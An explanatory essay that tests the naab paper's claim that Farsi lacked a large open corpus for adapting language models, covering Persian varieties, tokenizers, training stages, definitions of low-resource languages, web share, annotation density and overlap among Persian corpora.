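# Why Farsi and other lower-resource languages have lacked large open text corpora for adapting language models

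## The claim about Farsi and the terms it uses

Computer programs that write, translate or answer questions learn a language from large amounts of text. In 2022 four computer scientists at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran judged that Farsi, the official language of Iran, had too little text of the right kind and released a collection to fill the gap. They named it naab, a Persian word for pure.

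In *naab* (2022), Sadra Sabouri, Elnaz Rahmati, Soroush Gooran and Hossein Sameti describe their release of a cleaned collection of about 15 billion words of Farsi and give their reasons for it. The collection is on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. The team also released the raw text and their cleaning script, so that researchers who want different cleaning rules can apply their own.

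The case for all this takes up two short paragraphs of the introduction. Language models need vast amounts of text, the authors write, and large collections are "crucial for fine-tuning such models on a language for the first time". Researchers who work on languages like Farsi lack such collections and have found it hard to start. The opportunity may then lie "just in hands of a few companies or countries", and open science, meaning research whose data and methods other people can obtain, check and build on, may suffer. Laid out in order, the argument has five steps:

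1. Farsi is a lower-resource language, one with little usable material for language technology.
2. It lacks a huge open corpus, that is, a very large collection of text that anyone may download, inspect, reuse and share.
3. Fitting a pre-trained language model to a language for the first time takes such a corpus.
4. So the opportunity to do it falls to a few companies or countries.
5. This weakens open science.

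The original combines steps 1 and 2 in one sentence, which nearly equates a shortage of text with being a lower-resource language. These ideas are worth separating because a language might have plenty of text but lack other resources, such as labelled examples or software. It might also have plenty of text that nobody is free to share.

The move from step 3 to step 4 is also quick. The authors do not name the companies or countries they have in mind, or explain how those would get the text. Presumably the companies or countries would collect it themselves. The authors also mention that training takes a great deal of time and energy. This would keep small groups out even if they had all the text they wanted, so step 4 could be true for a reason that has little to do with corpora.

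*naab* says only that the shortage "can" lead to concentration and that concentration "can" weaken open science. The dataset's Hugging Face page, from the authors' laboratory, SLPL, omits the second "can". Sabouri, Rahmati and colleagues (2024) refer in their revised abstract to "low and mid-resource languages, such as Farsi", and say that large language models still perform worse in such languages than in English.

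### Persian and its varieties

Persian and Farsi are two names for the same language. Farsi is the Persian word for it, and Iran's language academy has asked since 2005 that "Persian" be used in English. In 2026, Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, listed about 82 million speakers of Iranian Persian, 65 million of them native. Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan, has about 33 million speakers, more than half of whom learned it as a second language. Tajik, the Persian of Tajikistan and parts of Uzbekistan, has a little over 10 million native speakers.

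People from the three countries can follow one another's formal speech, but they cannot all read one another's writing. Iran and Afghanistan use the Perso-Arabic script, an extended Arabic alphabet, while Tajikistan uses a form of Cyrillic from the Soviet era. "The Persian language" is written زبان فارسی in Tehran and Kabul and забони форсӣ in Dushanbe. *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (Merchant, Kakolu Ramarao and Tang, 2025) cites a former Tajik culture minister who said in 2008 that 90 to 95 percent of the population was not familiar with the Arabic script.

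Cyrillic spells out every vowel, while Perso-Arabic usually omits the short ones. The letters گرد can therefore stand for *gard* (dust), *gird* (round) or *gurd* (hero) in Tajik pronunciation. Perso-Arabic also mostly omits the *ezafe*, a short vowel that links a noun to whatever describes it. Merchant and colleagues give a sentence that can mean "Following yesterday's events, he resigned" or "Following the events, he resigned yesterday", depending on whether the reader supplies one unwritten *ezafe*.

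Careful writers of Persian use an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to separate a suffix from its word without a full space. In informal text, people often omit the character or type a space instead. "Houses" can therefore appear as خانه‌ها, خانهها or خانه ها, which readers recognize as the same word but programs process as three different strings.

Software can convert between the scripts, with some errors. Merchant and Tang (2025), in *ParsTranslit*, trained a model on all the available Tajik-Farsi datasets, and its character error rate was about 5 percent from Farsi to Tajik and 4 percent in the other direction. Even with perfect conversion, Tajik would add little to the supply of Persian text. In September 2023 the Tajik Wikipedia had 10.5 million words and the Persian one had 194 million.

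It therefore matters which variety of Persian a figure covers. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026), a University of Tehran review of Persian text resources, keeps Dari and Tajik separate from Iranian Persian because nearly all the data come from Iran, so adding up the speakers of all three would make the coverage look better than it is. Dataset labels are less precise. naab is labelled "fa", a two-letter code that does not distinguish Iranian Persian from Dari. Its cleaning script keeps only Perso-Arabic letters, which excludes Tajik written in Cyrillic. The Farsi in naab is probably Iranian Persian with a little Dari mixed in.

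### Corpora, tokens and language models

A corpus is a collection of text prepared for study or for training computer programs. Each row of naab holds only a paragraph of text, with no labels for names or grammar and no question-and-answer pairs.

A language model is a program that computes, for a given stretch of text, how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are the pieces that a tokenizer cuts text into before the model processes it. Each token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary, whose entries can be words, parts of words or single characters, as *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) explains in its account of building an Arabic model. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares ten tokenizers with vocabularies of 32,000 to 200,000 entries. The model's output depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and a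 model can have anywhere from millions to hundreds of billions of them.

How well the vocabulary suits the language makes a large difference. Akhlaghi, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025), in *Persian-Phi*, use this sentence to show it:

علی با دوستانش به مدرسه رفتند.
*Ali bā dustānash be madrese raftand.*
"Ali went to school with his friends."

The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 model has the Persian letters in its vocabulary but no Persian pieces longer than one letter. It cuts the sentence into 30 tokens: 24 letters, five spaces and the full stop. Akhlaghi and colleagues at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran trained a new tokenizer on the Persian Wikipedia using byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, here 5,000 entries. They then added the 4,921 entries that Llama 2 did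 not already have. The enlarged tokenizer needs 14 tokens for the same sentence, and most of its cuts fall at grammatical boundaries. It separates *dustān* (friends) from the ending that means "his", and *raft* (went) from the ending that makes the verb plural.

A model that needs 30 tokens where 14 would do has about twice as much to process. The gap also makes corpus sizes hard to compare when they are given in tokens. The six-word example takes five tokens a word with the old tokenizer and a little over two with the new one. At those rates, a billion tokens of Persian would be 200 million words with the old tokenizer and about 430 million with the new one. One short sentence is too little text to establish a general conversion rate, but it shows why a token count means little unless the tokenizer is named. Sabouri and colleagues counted naab in words.

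### Pre-training, continued pre-training and instruction tuning

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, starts with random parameters and trains the model to predict raw text. Given *Ali bā dustānash be madrese*, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that follows, *raft*. If the model gave that token probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Training lowers the average error over billions of tokens.

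Researchers call this method self-supervised because the text contains the answers, so nobody has to label anything. Some models learn by filling gaps instead of predicting endings. In masked language modelling, a model of the BERT family, which Google introduced in 2018, would receive the sentence with *dustān* hidden and have to restore the word. ParsBERT, a Persian model of this family, was pre-trained only on Persian text.

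Continued pre-training follows the same procedure but starts with a model that has already been pre-trained, largely in other languages, and trains it on raw Persian text. The sentence about Ali and the error formula are the same as before, but the model can now draw on its earlier training, including whatever it learned about schools and friends from English.

To make Persian-Phi, Akhlaghi and colleagues began with Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters trained in English. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. For the 4,921 new Persian tokens, those numbers were random at first, so *raft* had no connection to "went" or to anything else. Heavy training from such a start risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while it acquires new ones.

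The researchers therefore began with a warm-up phase. They translated simple English children's stories into Persian with Google Translate and trained the model on about 500 million tokens of alternating Persian and English passages. In that format, our sentence would appear next to "Ali went to school with his friends". By the end of the warm-up, the model's perplexity on such text was 2.45. Perplexity is the exponential of the average error, and 2.45 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41 percent. In the main phase, the model trained on a large body of filtered Persian web text and the Persian Wikipedia. For most of the model, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. This takes less computation and limits the damage to the model's English.

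Instruction tuning comes last and trains the model on requests paired with good answers. A request might ask, in Persian, who Ali went to school with, and the answer would be *bā dustānash*, "with his friends". The model still learns by predicting tokens, but it learns how to respond to requests. Raw text does not supply such pairs. A paragraph in naab may mention Ali and his friends, but someone has to write the question or translate one from another language. Akhlaghi and colleagues mixed Persian and English pairs at this stage, again to protect the model's English.

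### What the authors mean by fine-tuning

Researchers use "fine-tuning" for both later stages, continued pre-training and training on instructions. *TARAZ* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions about Persian culture, lists six models under the heading "Persian Fine-Tuned Models", though they were trained in quite different ways. Two of them, PersianMind and ParsT5, had continued pre-training. PersianMind is a Llama 2 model with 10,000 Persian tokens added to its vocabulary, trained on 2 billion tokens of Persian, and ParsT5 was trained by masked language modelling on 35 gigabytes of Persian text. Dorna is a Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions and was then trained on Persian ones. Maral was trained on a machine translation of Alpaca, a set of English instructions.

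By adapting language models, Sabouri and colleagues mostly mean continued pre-training. They recommend naab for "self-supervised training" and write that models such as BERT and T5 "can be fine-tuned on Farsi" with it. On the dataset page they suggest masked language modelling or any other self-supervised objective. They also have in mind n-gram models, simple older programs that count short sequences of words and have no earlier training to continue from. Their argument does not cover instruction tuning, and a corpus of bare paragraphs would be of little direct use for it.

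The distinction changes how much text step 3 requires. A group that wants better answers from a model with decent Persian needs a set of requests and answers, not a huge corpus. A group that starts from a model with almost no Persian needs raw text in bulk, such as the 2 billion tokens used for PersianMind. A group that starts from random parameters, as with ParsBERT, must teach the model everything from its corpus.

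The phrase "for the first time" fits Phi-3 Mini, whose tokenizer covered the Persian letters and little else in the language. It fits less well for a model like Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which *TARAZ* describes as having explicit Persian support before any Iranian group adapts it.

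## What "low-resource" means and whether Farsi is a low-resource language

Sabouri and colleagues assume that Farsi is a lower-resource language, which is true only for some resources. Farsi has tens of millions of speakers and a great deal of text online, but it lacks labelled data for many purposes and has far less text per speaker than the languages of some small, rich countries.

Researchers use "low-resource" loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of research on language processing. They found 4,789 that describe a language as low-resource or use a similar term. Those papers cover 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion. The label does not consistently follow the number of speakers or the health of the language.

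Researchers also give different reasons for calling a language low-resource. Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers from 2017 to 2023 on languages described as low-resource. Some of the papers cite poverty or politics, some a shortage of native speakers, linguists or devices, some missing data or software, and some the community's lack of say in what gets built. Missing data came up most often, and it was usually labelled data, which accounted for 39.8 percent of cases, compared with 6.9 percent for lack of text online and 1.7 percent for lack of digitized text. The naab team were concerned about raw text, so they were using "low-resource" in one of its less common senses.

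### What a language can be short of

Some low-resource languages have few speakers. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (Hedderich, Lange and colleagues, 2020) mentions Yongning Na, a Sino-Tibetan language with about 40,000 speakers, for which researchers had 3,000 written sentences. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 by counting the large corpora, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts that cover each one. Languages with more speakers tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.456, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly.

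Other languages have many speakers but little text online. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares Dutch with Somali. Dutch had about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had about 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. That is one article for every 15 Dutch speakers and one for every 3,300 Somali speakers.

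The total amount of text in a language limits what a model can learn, however many people speak the language. Text per speaker is a better guide to how much of a community's writing has reached the web.

Labelled data can be scarce even where raw text is abundant, because a person usually has to add the labels, which takes time, money and some expertise. In the sentence about Ali and his friends, a label might mark *Ali* as a person's name or *raft* as a verb.

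Finally, researchers may pay a language little attention. In two large catalogues, Joshi and colleagues found 69 datasets containing Dutch and two containing Somali. Conference papers mentioned Dutch increasingly often but barely mentioned Somali until recently.

### The six classes of Joshi and colleagues

The best-known attempt to rank languages by available data comes from the same comparison, in which Joshi and colleagues at Microsoft Research India placed 2,485 languages in six classes. They measured labelled data by counting datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) in the United States and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA), and raw text by counting Wikipedia pages.

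| Class | Name | Languages | Examples | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | Warlpiri, Dahalo | Virtually none |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | Cherokee, Greenlandic | Some raw text, almost no labels |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | Zulu, Irish | A few labelled datasets |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | Indonesian, Hebrew | Strong web presence, too few labels |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | Dutch, Korean | Raw text close to class 5, fewer labels |
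| 5 | The Winners | 7 | English, Japanese | Plenty of both |

The field's standard taxonomy puts Persian in class 4. Two later projects, *Global MMLU* (2024), an exam for language models in 42 languages, and *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection of instructions, merge classes 4 and 5 into a "high" group that includes Persian. Persian is not one of the seven languages in class 5, which are English, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Arabic and Mandarin. So two years before naab appeared, the taxonomy already placed Persian among the 25 best-supplied of nearly 2,500 languages, with plenty of raw text but a shortage of labels.

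The classes are crude, however, because each dataset counts as one unit, whether it holds a hundred sentences or a million. Joshi and colleagues defend this by arguing that sizes can't be compared across tasks, since speech is measured in hours and translations in sentence pairs. Their catalogues also miss datasets that researchers post elsewhere, and *Beyond Catalogue Counts* (2026) notes how often researchers rely on catalogue statistics when they label a language low-resource. When Massoud and Ahmadi compared the classes with their own scores, the language in the higher class also had the higher score in 96.2 percent of pairs of languages from different classes. Yet the classes explained only 61 percent of the variation in scores, and languages in class 0 had scores from 0 to 60.

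Other researchers define the categories differently. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) classes a language as medium-resource if it makes up between 0.1 and 1 percent of Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. Persian and Arabic both fall in that range, although Joshi and colleagues put Arabic in their top class. Indonesian, which they put in class 3, counts as high-resource. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, calls the definition "somewhat arbitrary" and uses the number of translated documents. A language is high-resource if it has more than 50 million document pairs, mid-resource if it has more than 1 million, and zero-resource if it has fewer than 1,000. MIZAN, a single English-Persian collection, has just over 1 million sentence pairs, so Persian would be at least mid-resource if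 each pair counted as a document.

None of these schemes puts Persian in its lowest group, though they disagree about whether it belongs in the highest.

### Low-resource for what?

Hedderich and colleagues apply the label to a situation instead of a language. For a planned piece of work, they ask whether there are labelled examples for the task in the language, whether there is unlabelled text in the language and on the subject, and whether there is other help, such as labelled data in a related language, a dictionary or a translation program.

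What counts as low-resource depends on the task. In work on part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, verb and so on, one team treated languages with fewer than 10,000 labelled tokens as low-resource. In text generation, another team applied the term to a setting with 350,000 labelled examples. Hedderich and colleagues conclude that low-resource is a spectrum with no hard threshold, and point out that even English is low-resource in some specialist domains.

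On this view, whether Farsi is low-resource depends on the task, the domain and the type of data. There is ample labelled data for recognizing names in Persian news, but perhaps almost none for recognizing drug names in Persian hospital notes. Continued pre-training mostly needs unlabelled text, which Farsi has plenty of.

Farsi's inclusion in a US programme for low-resource languages seems to point the other way. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the programme, called Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents (LORELEI), to build language technology for emergencies such as natural disasters and disease outbreaks. Farsi was one of more than two dozen languages it covered. *LORELEI Farsi Representative Language Pack* (Tracey, Strassel and colleagues, 2024) describes the Farsi data that the Linguistic Data Consortium collected for the programme.

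Farsi's inclusion in the programme is only limited evidence that it is a low-resource language. The programme had "incident" languages, which tested how well systems coped with a language revealed only when the evaluation began, and "representative" languages, which its organizers chose to cover a broad range of language types. Farsi was a representative language, so the organizers could have chosen it for its grammar, regardless of its resources.

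The Farsi pack holds 250 million words of text. Annotators marked names in about 75,000 of those words, or roughly one in 3,300, and analysed about 22,000 in greater detail. The programme, which had American defence funding, could gather Farsi text on a large scale but labelled very little of it. Some of that gap is normal, since labelling is slow in any language and the programme may not have wanted more.

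### Persian's share of the web

An August 2026 University of Tehran review by Mortazavi and colleagues begins with the amount of Persian online, using two measurements from July 2026 that rely on different methods.

W3Techs, a firm that surveys websites, found Persian on about 0.9 percent of the sites whose language it could identify, compared with 49.6 percent for English, 1.6 percent for Turkish and 0.6 percent for Arabic. Common Crawl, which counts pages and uses a program to detect each page's main language, had Persian at 0.70 percent, English at 40.58 percent, Turkish at 1.35 percent and Arabic at 0.65 percent. The two sets of figures are not averaged here because W3Techs counts sites and Common Crawl counts pages. Neither counts words. Both put Persian within roughly the top twenty languages. The W3Techs share had been above 1 percent some months earlier, so any rank needs a date.

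Persian's share of the web, 0.7 to 0.9 percent, is only slightly below its speakers' share of the world's population. Iranian Persian has 82 million speakers, or about 1 percent of the population. But the detectors probably count Dari pages as Persian too, and adding Dari's speakers raises the population share to about 1.4 percent, which makes Persian look moderately under-represented. Arabic has several times as many speakers as Persian but a smaller share of the web on both measures. Turkish has about twice Persian's share with a broadly similar number of speakers.

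### The density of Persian labels

The Tehran review focuses mainly on labelled data. It lists 34 Persian text resources that researchers had described publicly by July 2026. Nine are collections of text, three of which contain matched pairs, such as English and Persian or colloquial and formal Persian. Thirteen carry linguistic labels, such as parts of speech, names or the links between pronouns and the people they refer to. The other twelve are for tasks such as judging sentiment, answering questions, summarizing news and testing language models.

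That is a lot of material. To find out whether it is a lot for a language of Persian's size, the reviewers compared Persian with English one task at a time and corrected for how much of each language is on the web. They kept the tasks separate because a labelled word and a labelled question are different units of work and cannot be usefully added together.

The correction is the ratio of the two languages' shares of Common Crawl pages:

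*R* = 0.7039 / 40.5782 = 0.01735

Persian has about 1.7 percent as many web pages as English. For each task, the reviewers divided the size of a Persian dataset by the size of an English one, then divided the result by this page ratio to get what they call web-normalized annotation density. A density above 1 means that Persian has more labelled data, relative to English, than would be expected from its web presence, and a density below 1 means it has less.

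Natural-language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The main Persian dataset for this task has 10,367 examples, while two standard English datasets have about 1.003 million between them. Persian therefore has about 1.03 percent as many examples as English. Its web presence is about 1.735 percent of English's, so it has about 60 percent of the examples that its web presence would predict.

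The result is very different for dependency parsing, which marks how the words in a sentence depend on one another. Two Persian collections have 645,790 labelled tokens, against 1,102,940 in thirteen English ones, giving a ratio of 0.586 and a density of 33.8. The reviewers did the same calculation for two more tasks. The last column below is a further calculation from their figures, showing the amount of Persian data at which the density would be exactly 1.

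| Task | Persian data | English data | Ratio | Density | Persian data for a density of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news | 1,029,822 tokens | 301,418 tokens | 3.42 | 197.0 | about 5,200 tokens |
| Dependency parsing | 645,790 tokens | 1,102,940 tokens | 0.586 | 33.8 | about 19,100 tokens |
| News summaries | 93,207 articles | 312,084 articles | 0.299 | 17.2 | about 5,400 articles |
| Inference | 10,367 examples | about 1,003,000 examples | 0.0103 | 0.60 | about 17,400 examples |

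Mortazavi and colleagues set out to describe Persian as "annotation-scarce", but narrowed the claim because of these figures. They now mean that labels are concentrated in some areas and missing, incompatible, hard to obtain or badly documented in others, rather than that Persian has few labels for its size. For example, the Persian data for recognizing names come almost entirely from news, with little for medicine, law, science or conversation. The only collection the review lists for distinguishing the senses of a word was labelled automatically. Data on which chatbot answers people prefer, and sets of instructions with good responses, are "poorly documented".

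The reviewers acknowledge the measure's weaknesses and do not average it across tasks. Each result depends on the English dataset they picked. The density of 197 for names in news is so high because the English figure comes from a single 2003 benchmark, and English has much more labelled text than that. Bringing the density down to 1 would take about 59 million labelled English tokens, so it is probably above 1 even if 197 is unreliable. The 0.60 is less certain because about 7,000 more Persian examples would raise it to 1, and the comparison leaves out a Persian benchmark that includes some inference questions.

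A more serious problem with the baseline is that it doesn't show whether Persian has enough labels for a given task. For names in news, a density of 1 would mean about 5,200 labelled tokens, roughly half the cutoff one team used for low-resource languages in part-of-speech tagging. A program does not need less training to find names in a language because that language has fewer web pages. Density can also rise without any new labelling. If Persian's share of the web halved, every density in the table would double. The measure does show whether Persian has its proportional share of labels, which is useful to know.

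The review acknowledges other limits. Its 34 resources are a selection and exclude those that companies and institutions keep private. It judged quality from published descriptions, without relabelling samples or checking that every dataset can still be downloaded. Its counts also do not show why the gaps arose. Money, access to labelling platforms, academic incentives and geopolitical restrictions could all have contributed, but finding out would take interviews, surveys or studies of funding. The gaps also do not establish why language models do badly on some Persian tests, since weak pre-training, a poor tokenizer or the design of the test could produce the same errors.

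### Finnish, Somali and the Bible

Comparing Persian with languages in very different positions makes it easier to see how much work each definition is doing.

Finnish has only about 5 million speakers, in a rich country with a great deal of writing online. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of web text in almost 200 languages, made by a mainly European academic consortium. The collection has 73 billion tokens of Finnish, about the same as the 72.9 billion in the largest Persian corpus in the Tehran review. That is about 14,000 tokens for each Finnish speaker and about 1,100 for each native speaker of Iranian Persian. The two teams prepared and counted their text differently, so the thirteenfold gap is rough, but it is too large to be explained by those differences alone.

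Persian and Finnish have about the same total amount of text, so Persian is not obviously worse off for training a model. It is clearly worse off in how fully its population's writing is available. Basque has 3.2 billion tokens in HPLT 3.0, or several thousand per speaker, which is well above the Persian figure. That total is still a small fraction of the text available for a Persian model, and researchers still call Basque low-resource. Massoud and Ahmadi find that Basque and Welsh score far higher than their populations would suggest, which they attribute to dedicated work by institutions and communities.

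Joshi and colleagues classify languages by their total resources, which favours languages with many speakers. Danish and Estonian are in class 3, one class below Persian, according to *XTREME-UP* (2023), a benchmark for under-represented languages. Yet when Hedderich and colleagues compared the language-processing tasks researchers had tackled in six languages, Estonian, with about 1 million speakers, was better covered than four African and American languages with between 1.5 million and 60 million speakers each.

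Amharic and Somali have many speakers but lack nearly every other resource. Joshi and colleagues give Amharic 22 million speakers and put it in class 2. One group of researchers quoted by Nigatu and colleagues blames a lack of well-annotated datasets, computing resources and expert researchers. The naab team's premise holds for languages like these, in the sense the team needed. Persian and Amharic can both be called "low-resource", but researchers looking for raw text in Persian are in a very different situation from those looking for it in Amharic.

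Some languages have web text, but nearly all of it is of one kind. Oepen and colleagues report that biblical websites supply more than half the documents in up to 25 of their language datasets, most of them for African languages. Such a language passes a simple test of web presence and earns credit in Massoud and Ahmadi's index, which records whether a language appears in a corpus but not how much text is there or what it is about. On the *Omnilingual MT* scale, a language with a Bible translation and little else would rank above zero-resource. A model trained on that text would learn very little about how people write news reports, complaints or messages to friends.

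Text for testing is also scarce. Massoud and Ahmadi had to use Bible verses to compare translation quality across 807 languages, because no other text exists in so many languages. They acknowledge that this limits their results to one genre.

Persian text is far more varied, with news, blogs, film subtitles, novels and poetry. But Mortazavi and colleagues note that it still contains few clinical notes, contracts or private conversations, and little regional usage. Variety is also a resource, but the usual counts don't measure it.

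Labels can also make a language seem to have less data than it does. Malay scores only 24 in Massoud and Ahmadi's index, although it has about 250 million speakers according to their source. This is because researchers label most of the data from the wider Malay-Indonesian family as Indonesian, which ranks eleventh. Dari data may be undercounted in the same way where datasets label it as Persian.

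### Which shortage the naab argument needs

Farsi is not low-resource by number of speakers, total web text or research attention. Researchers have published dozens of Farsi datasets, and in 2026 they held a first workshop on language models for the Iranian language family. Farsi ranks in the middle for text per speaker, far behind Finnish, because its share of web text is equal to or somewhat below its speakers' share of the world's population. It has plenty of labelled data for a few tasks but little for many others.

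The naab argument depends on Farsi having lacked a large corpus for continued pre-training, and none of this settles whether it did. A language can have plenty of text on the web that nobody has collected, cleaned and released for download. Step 2, the lack of a huge open corpus, could therefore have been true in 2022 even though step 1 was true only in senses that have little to do with raw text.

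Mortazavi and colleagues warn that calling Persian simply low-resource can encourage more web crawling where raw text is already plentiful. They would prefer to make existing datasets easier to find and combine, and to label text from hospitals, courts and ordinary conversation. For adapting a language model, the most obvious gap is in Persian instruction and preference data.

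## How much open Persian text there is

Step 2 of the naab argument, that Farsi lacked a huge open corpus, can be tested by adding up the text that researchers had released by 2022 and the text they have released since. The sizes are easy to find but hard to add, because teams measure in different units and many have collected the same web pages.

Early Persian corpora were small. *PREDICT* (2021), a paper on a program that finds a Persian word from a description of its meaning, lists sources that include the Uppsala Persian Corpus (2.7 million tokens), the Hamshahri newspaper collection (166,774 documents), and the Persian Wikipedia of March 2020 (609,850 articles).

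Larger collections came from the web. *Matina* (Hosseinbeigi, Taherinezhad et al., 2025) reports that MirasText has 2.8 million articles from more than 250 news websites and that hmBlogs has 20 million blog posts written over 15 years. The paper's own corpus, also called Matina, has 72.9 billion tokens. Two multilingual collections also contain a lot of Persian. *FineWeb2* (2025), from Hugging Face, has 39.7 billion words of it. HPLT v2, the release before HPLT 3.0, has 88.6 billion words of Iranian Persian, according to *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert et al., 2025).

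The table gives each size in the units its makers chose.

| Corpus | Year | Size | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamshahri | 2009 | 166,774 documents | One Tehran newspaper |
| MirasText | 2018 | 1.43 billion tokens | News websites |
| Persian NLP | 2020 | 70 GB | Common Crawl, MirasText and six smaller sets |
| hmBlogs | 2021 | 6.8 billion tokens | Blogs |
| naab | 2022 | 15.0 billion words, 129 GB | Common Crawl, other websites, social media |
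| Targoman | 2022 | 41 billion tokens, 65 million documents | Blogs, forums, literature, educational sites |
| Matina | 2025 | 72.9 billion tokens | Earlier web collections, new crawls, books, papers |
| HPLT v2 (Iranian Persian) | 2025 | 88.6 billion words, 90.5 million documents | Internet Archive and Common Crawl |
| FineWeb2 (Persian) | 2025 | 39.7 billion words, 58.8 million documents, 305 GB | Common Crawl |

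Most of these are open, at least in that people can download them. Targoman may be an exception, because Hosseinbeigi and colleagues report problems with its licence and with access.

### Words, tokens and gigabytes

The size of the sentence about Ali and his friends depends on the unit used to measure it. The sentence has six words. It takes up 54 bytes in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, which uses two bytes for each of its 24 Persian letters and one for each space and the full stop. The English translation has seven words but takes up 36 bytes. Llama 2's tokenizer splits the Persian sentence into 30 tokens, and Persian-Phi's splits it into 14.

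Comparing corpora by gigabytes overstates how much Persian text there is relative to English. The naab corpus holds 15 billion words in 129 GB, or about 8.6 bytes per word. English text in HPLT v2 has about six characters per word, including spaces, and nearly every English character takes one byte, so 129 GB of English would hold about 22 billion words.

Token counts cause more trouble, partly because people use "token" in two senses. Burchell and colleagues count anything between two spaces as a token, which is roughly a word. Oepen and colleagues recounted the same release, HPLT v2, with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 model. The English count rose from 2.86 trillion to 3.9 trillion, or about 1.4 Gemma tokens per word. The Finnish count rose from 18.5 billion to 53 billion, or about 2.9 per word, because Finnish words are long and the tokenizer breaks them into more pieces. As a result,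 the same Finnish text looks about twice as large relative to English in Gemma tokens as it does in words.

Persian papers also mix the two senses of "token". Hosseinbeigi and colleagues measured Matina with the Llama 3.1 tokenizer, but the figure they give for naab, around 15 billion tokens, is a count of words by Sabouri and colleagues. Comparing the two figures directly makes Matina look almost five times as large as naab. If the Llama 3.1 tokenizer needs two tokens for an average Persian word, Matina has about 36 billion words and is about 2.4 times as large. If it needs three, Matina has about 24 billion words. In either case, FineWeb2 probably has more Persian than Matina, although its figure in the table is much lower.

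Persian word counts are slightly unreliable. Some writers type a full space before a suffix where careful spelling uses a zero-width non-joiner, and any count based on spaces then treats the suffix as a separate word.

### One page, many corpora

Adding up the whole table could count the same article nine times or more. A Persian news article that Common Crawl archived in 2019 could appear twice in naab, because two of naab's five parts contain text from Common Crawl, and a third time if it came from a site that MirasText covers. It could also appear twice in Matina, once in FineWeb2, once in MirasText and twice in Persian NLP, all of which the table lists separately. Other websites may also have republished the article, a practice that Hosseinbeigi and colleagues found to be common among Persian news agencies.

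naab is a good case to take apart because Sabouri and colleagues give the size of every part.

| Part of naab | Words | Share of words | Paragraphs | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian NLP | 7.62 billion | 51% | 13.3 million | Mostly Common Crawl |
| OSCAR-fa | 4.19 billion | 28% | 60.1 million | Common Crawl |
| AGP | 2.78 billion | 19% | 141.9 million | Other websites and social media |
| LSCP | 0.27 billion | 2% | 15.2 million | Casual sentences |
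| Telegram | 0.10 billion | 1% | 6.5 million | Public channels |

The largest part of naab, Persian NLP, is the 2020 collection from the first table, which combines eight corpora. The sizes Sabouri and colleagues list for the eight add up to about 79 GB. Common Crawl accounts for 65 GB of that, MirasText for 12 GB and an older web collection for 1 GB. The Persian Wikipedia, the Leipzig Corpora, Voice of America news, a set of poems and the Persian side of a translation corpus make up the remaining 1.4 GB. If cleaning removed about the same proportion from each corpus, about 6.2 billion of Persian NLP's words come from Common Crawl. OSCAR-fa is also Common Crawl text, which another team had sorted by language and filtered. Adding it brings the Common Crawl total to about 10.4 billion words, or 70 percent of naab.

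It is unclear how much of the 10.4 billion is duplicated text. The cleaning script removes characters that do not belong in Farsi, standardizes variant letter shapes, reduces runs of spaces to one, and deletes empty and very short lines, but it does not check for repeated text. OSCAR-fa had been deduplicated before it was added to naab, but that only removed repeats within OSCAR-fa. In the worst case for this pair, all of OSCAR-fa is also in Persian NLP, and naab has about 10.8 billion words of distinct text instead of 15 billion. The real overlap is probably smaller, though repeats inside the other parts would lower the total further.

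The release of naab made 2.9 billion words public for the first time, 19 percent of its total. They come from AGP, a private corpus owned by the Iranian speech-technology company ASR Gooyesh Pardaz, which let the team release it, and from Telegram messages the team gathered itself. People could already download the rest in some form.

Matina has a similar make-up but more new material. Two multilingual collections made from Common Crawl, CulturaX and MADLAD-400, supplied 49.6 billion of its 72.9 billion tokens, or 68 percent. The team's own crawl of Persian websites supplied 14.8 billion, academic papers 3.5 billion, books 2.8 billion and social media 2.1 billion. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues cleaned the text from both collections again, discarding nearly 70 percent of the CulturaX documents but only 7 percent of those from MADLAD-400. They also searched for near-duplicates, which naab's script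 does not do, but only within related groups of documents, so some pages may still appear in both the CulturaX and MADLAD-400 text.

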